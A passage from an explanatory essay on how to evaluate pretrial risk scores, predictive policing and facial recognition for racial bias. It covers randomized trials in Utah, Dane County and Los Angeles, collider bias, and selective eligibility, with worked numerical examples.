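Utah judges made their first decision from an online file, without a hearing. The researchers obtained the same material, including the officer's sworn statement, and used a language model to turn the text into variables they could adjust for. Because there was no hearing, the assumption that the file explains the decision is much easier to believe than in Dane County, where a lawyer's remarks might have influenced the judge without leaving a record. The trial left out some defendants with records from other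 states because Utah's software couldn't read those records.

Utah's judges were much harsher than the recommendations they received, the reverse of Dane County.

| Share of all cases | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommends release, judge releases | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| PSA recommends release, judge requires cash | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| PSA doesn't recommend release, judge releases | 5.0% | 5.6% |
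| PSA doesn't recommend release, judge requires cash | 29.0% | 30.3% |

"Release" here means that the judge asked for no cash. The PSA raised the share released (the sum of the first and third rows) from 18.3% to 23.6%. In Dane County it left the share almost unchanged. The same nine-factor score can therefore have different effects in different places, depending on the local formula that converts scores into recommendations and on how harsh the judges already were. If black and white defendants appear before different judges, the score could affect the two groups differently for the same reason.

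### Do judges depart from scores more often for one race?

Judges often override risk scores. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research and conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If judges override a score mostly to be harsher on black defendants, their decisions will depend on race even if the score ignores it.

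There is some evidence of this. In a 2019 study of bail in Kentucky, the economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation against cash bail for moderate-risk black defendants than for similar white defendants.

An override rate doesn't measure how judges respond to a score. Among people the PSA recommended for release, the Utah judges required cash from 80% when they hadn't seen the recommendation and from 72% when they had. Seeing the recommendation moved judges towards it, though the 72% figure alone could suggest that they were rejecting it. Across all cases, agreement with the recommendation rose by about six points in both trials. Testing whether judges respond differently by race would require comparing that rise for black and white defendants.

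Racial differences in overrides are also measured only among arrested people, so collider bias can affect them. If Kentucky's officers arrested black people on weaker evidence, Albright's comparison would understate racial bias in overrides. If black defendants instead had stronger cases against them than white defendants with the same score, the comparison would overstate that bias.

Not every override is a mistake. In Utah, among people whom the PSA recommended for release and whose judges didn't see it, 14.0% of those who had to post cash had a new crime recorded within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released without cash bail. The judges may have noticed real danger in the officers' statements, or cash bail may itself have done harm, for example by causing people to lose their jobs. We can't tell from the raw figures how much each contributed. This relates to Imai, Shin and colleagues'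 main complaint about risk scores, that they estimate what a person will do if released without bail but not whether bail would change it.

### When only rearrested people get a second score

The advantage of randomising after the arrest lasts only until the defendant's next arrest, because the first score may have changed the judge's decision and so made that next arrest more or less likely. Jiang and colleagues studied this problem, called selective eligibility, in an extended version of the Dane County data.

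| | Cases | With the PSA | Without the PSA | New crime, with the PSA | New crime, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 4,445 | 2,210 | 2,235 | 31.7% | 29.2% |
| Second case | 968 | 488 | 480 | 43.0% | 42.7% |
| Third case | 315 | 164 | 151 | 53.0% | 45.0% |

The new-crime rate rises with each successive case, so people who come back differ from those who don't. Keeping only first cases avoids the selection problem, but the county then learns nothing about the people who return most often.

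Comparing people by what happened in an earlier case can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 defendants have a first judge who sees the score and 1,000 have one who doesn't. In each group, 100 people would return with a new crime whether or not the judge saw the score. Another 50 would return only if he saw it, because the score leads him to release them. After a second case, 40% of those who return either way commit another crime, compared with 10% of those who return only if the first judge saw the score.

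| | First judge saw the score | First judge didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Second cases | 150 | 100 |
| New crimes after a second case | 45 (30%) | 40 (40%) |
| New crimes after either case | 195 | 140 |

Counting from the first arrest, the first score led to 55 more crimes. Among people with a second case, it seems to have reduced the crime rate by ten percentage points, but that figure is misleading because the score brought 50 lower-risk people back into the data.

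Jiang and colleagues avoid this by fixing a person's history before asking about the next score. Let z₁ be 1 if the first judge saw the PSA and 0 if not, and let S₂(z₁) be 1 if the person would then have a second case. Y₂(z₁, z₂) is the outcome of that second case, where z₂ says whether the second judge saw the PSA. The eligible treatment effect is:

E[Y₂(z₁, 1) − Y₂(z₁, 0) | S₂(z₁) = 1]

The example has one such effect for the 150 people who return after a first score and another for the 100 who return without one. Each is easy to estimate because the digit of the second case number randomly divides the people who return. Comparing the two effects is harder because they concern different people.

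The method rests on these assumptions:

- A PSA that a judge will see in a later case doesn't affect what happens before it.
- Among eligible people with the same history and recorded details, chance decides who gets the next PSA.
- Every eligible person could end up either with it or without it.
- One person's PSA doesn't affect anyone else.

The case numbers guarantee the middle two items on the list, and Raji and Liu's argument about consistent judges is an objection to the last. None of the items concerns why people are arrested again, so the estimated effect of the second PSA is still valid for the people police rearrest, even if police choose them for unrecorded reasons.

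To compare whole policies, Jiang and colleagues add up the expected number of new crimes over a person's first three cases, counting zero for a case that never happens. They estimate this total for a judge who always has the PSA and for one who never does. In a simple weighted version of the calculation, a person with three even case numbers in a row counts eight times in the estimate of what happens after a third PSA, because the chance of that sequence is one in eight. This would be simpler in Utah, where each defendant stayed in one condition throughout. A researcher there could count every new crime after a first arrest in each group and divide by the number of defendants in that group.

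The PSA made the judge more likely to follow the recommendation in a defendant's first and second cases. In third cases, the effect was significant only for defendants whose judge had also seen the PSA in both earlier cases. By the third case there are four possible histories, each with or without a third PSA, so the 315 third cases average about 39 per combination.

None of the effects on outcomes in a particular case was significant, but the total number of new crimes was significantly higher when the judge always had the PSA. This result deserves attention because an analysis of first cases would miss such an effect. However, it is one significant result among 24 estimates, about as many as chance alone would produce at the 5% level.

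These estimates combine all races. Splitting them by race would bring back the original problem, because police may rearrest black and white people for different conduct. Counting from the first arrest avoids comparing such different groups, but the count still depends on how readily police arrest each group.

### Tools that direct the police

Some tools are used before anyone is arrested, such as predictive policing software, which forecasts where crimes will happen so that officers can patrol there. If the software changes who is arrested, arrest is an outcome of the treatment, and a researcher can no longer start with a list of arrested people.

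Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) describe the best-known trial, which took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. Their model, adapted from earthquake research, assumes that each crime temporarily makes others more likely nearby. Each day, random assignment determined whether officers received 20 locations chosen by the model or 20 chosen by human analysts.

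*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared the racial and ethnic make-up of arrests on the two kinds of day in the trial and found no significant difference. Total arrests in each division were lower or unchanged on the model's days. There were more arrests in the places the model picked, but not after adjusting for the higher crime there.

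The random choice of days makes the comparison credible, but the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* notes that several of the 2015 study's authors had a financial stake in PredPol, the company that sold the software. The trial also compares the model only with analysts. If analysts already send too many patrols to minority neighbourhoods, a model that does the same will pass. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing Systems in Baltimore City* (2026) distinguishes the make-up of arrests from where a system sends the police. The arrest measure leaves out residents whom officers stop and search but do not arrest, while the patrol measure includes them.

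Another weakness of using the share of arrests is that it can stay the same while arrests rise. Suppose 60 of 100 arrests are of minority residents on days when an analyst chooses the locations, and 120 of 200 on days when a model does. The share is 60% both times, but twice as many minority residents are arrested. If there are 1,000 minority residents and 1,000 other residents, the gap in arrest rates grows from two percentage points (6% versus 4%) to four (12% versus 8%). An unchanged share means only that the tool multiplied every group's arrests by the same number. We can rule out this kind of increase in Los Angeles only because the division arrest totals didn't rise.

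Adjusting for crime needs similar care. Arrests per crime is a reasonable measure of how officers respond to a crime once they are in a place. But the model determines where officers go, so the adjustment removes any extra arrests that come from sending them to areas with more crime. People who live in those areas may regard those extra arrests as the burden.

An audit of what happens next in court could give badly wrong results. In the same example, the analyst days might produce 50 serious and 50 minor cases, and the model days 50 serious and 150 minor ones, with the same mix in both racial groups. A judge detains 60% of people in serious cases and 20% in minor ones.

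| | Analyst days | Model days |
|---|---|---|
| Minority residents arrested | 60 | 120 |
| Other residents arrested | 40 | 80 |
| Share of arrested people detained | 40% | 30% |
| Minority residents detained | 24 | 36 |
| Other residents detained | 16 | 24 |

The model put 20 more people in jail, 12 of them from the minority, even though the detention rate among arrested people was ten points lower in each group. Randomising the days doesn't fix a comparison that starts from the court files, because the model changed who is in them, so the comparison has to start from the days or the residents.

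### Facial recognition

Facial recognition affects arrests more directly, by suggesting a suspect. In 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a black man, after software matched his driving licence photo to a shoplifter on a security video. He belongs to the principal stratum of people whom police would arrest only if they used the tool. Auditors can't identify this stratum from arrest records alone.

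Tests of how often the software confuses faces of different races can't show how many such people there are, because that also depends on whose photos police search, how often they search and whether they look for other evidence before making an arrest. A 2022 study by Thaddeus Johnson and three co-authors found larger gaps between black and white arrest rates in American cities where police used facial recognition. Using rates avoids the problem with shares. But the cities chose to buy the software, and a city with more intensive policing might have both a larger gap and a greater interest in buying it.

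In a stronger design, a department would randomly decide which eligible investigations may use a search, and the study would count arrests of people of each race per investigation, including investigations that end without an arrest. The study should also count arrests that prove to be mistaken, since a tool could lead police to arrest innocent people in place of guilty ones without changing the racial mix of arrests.
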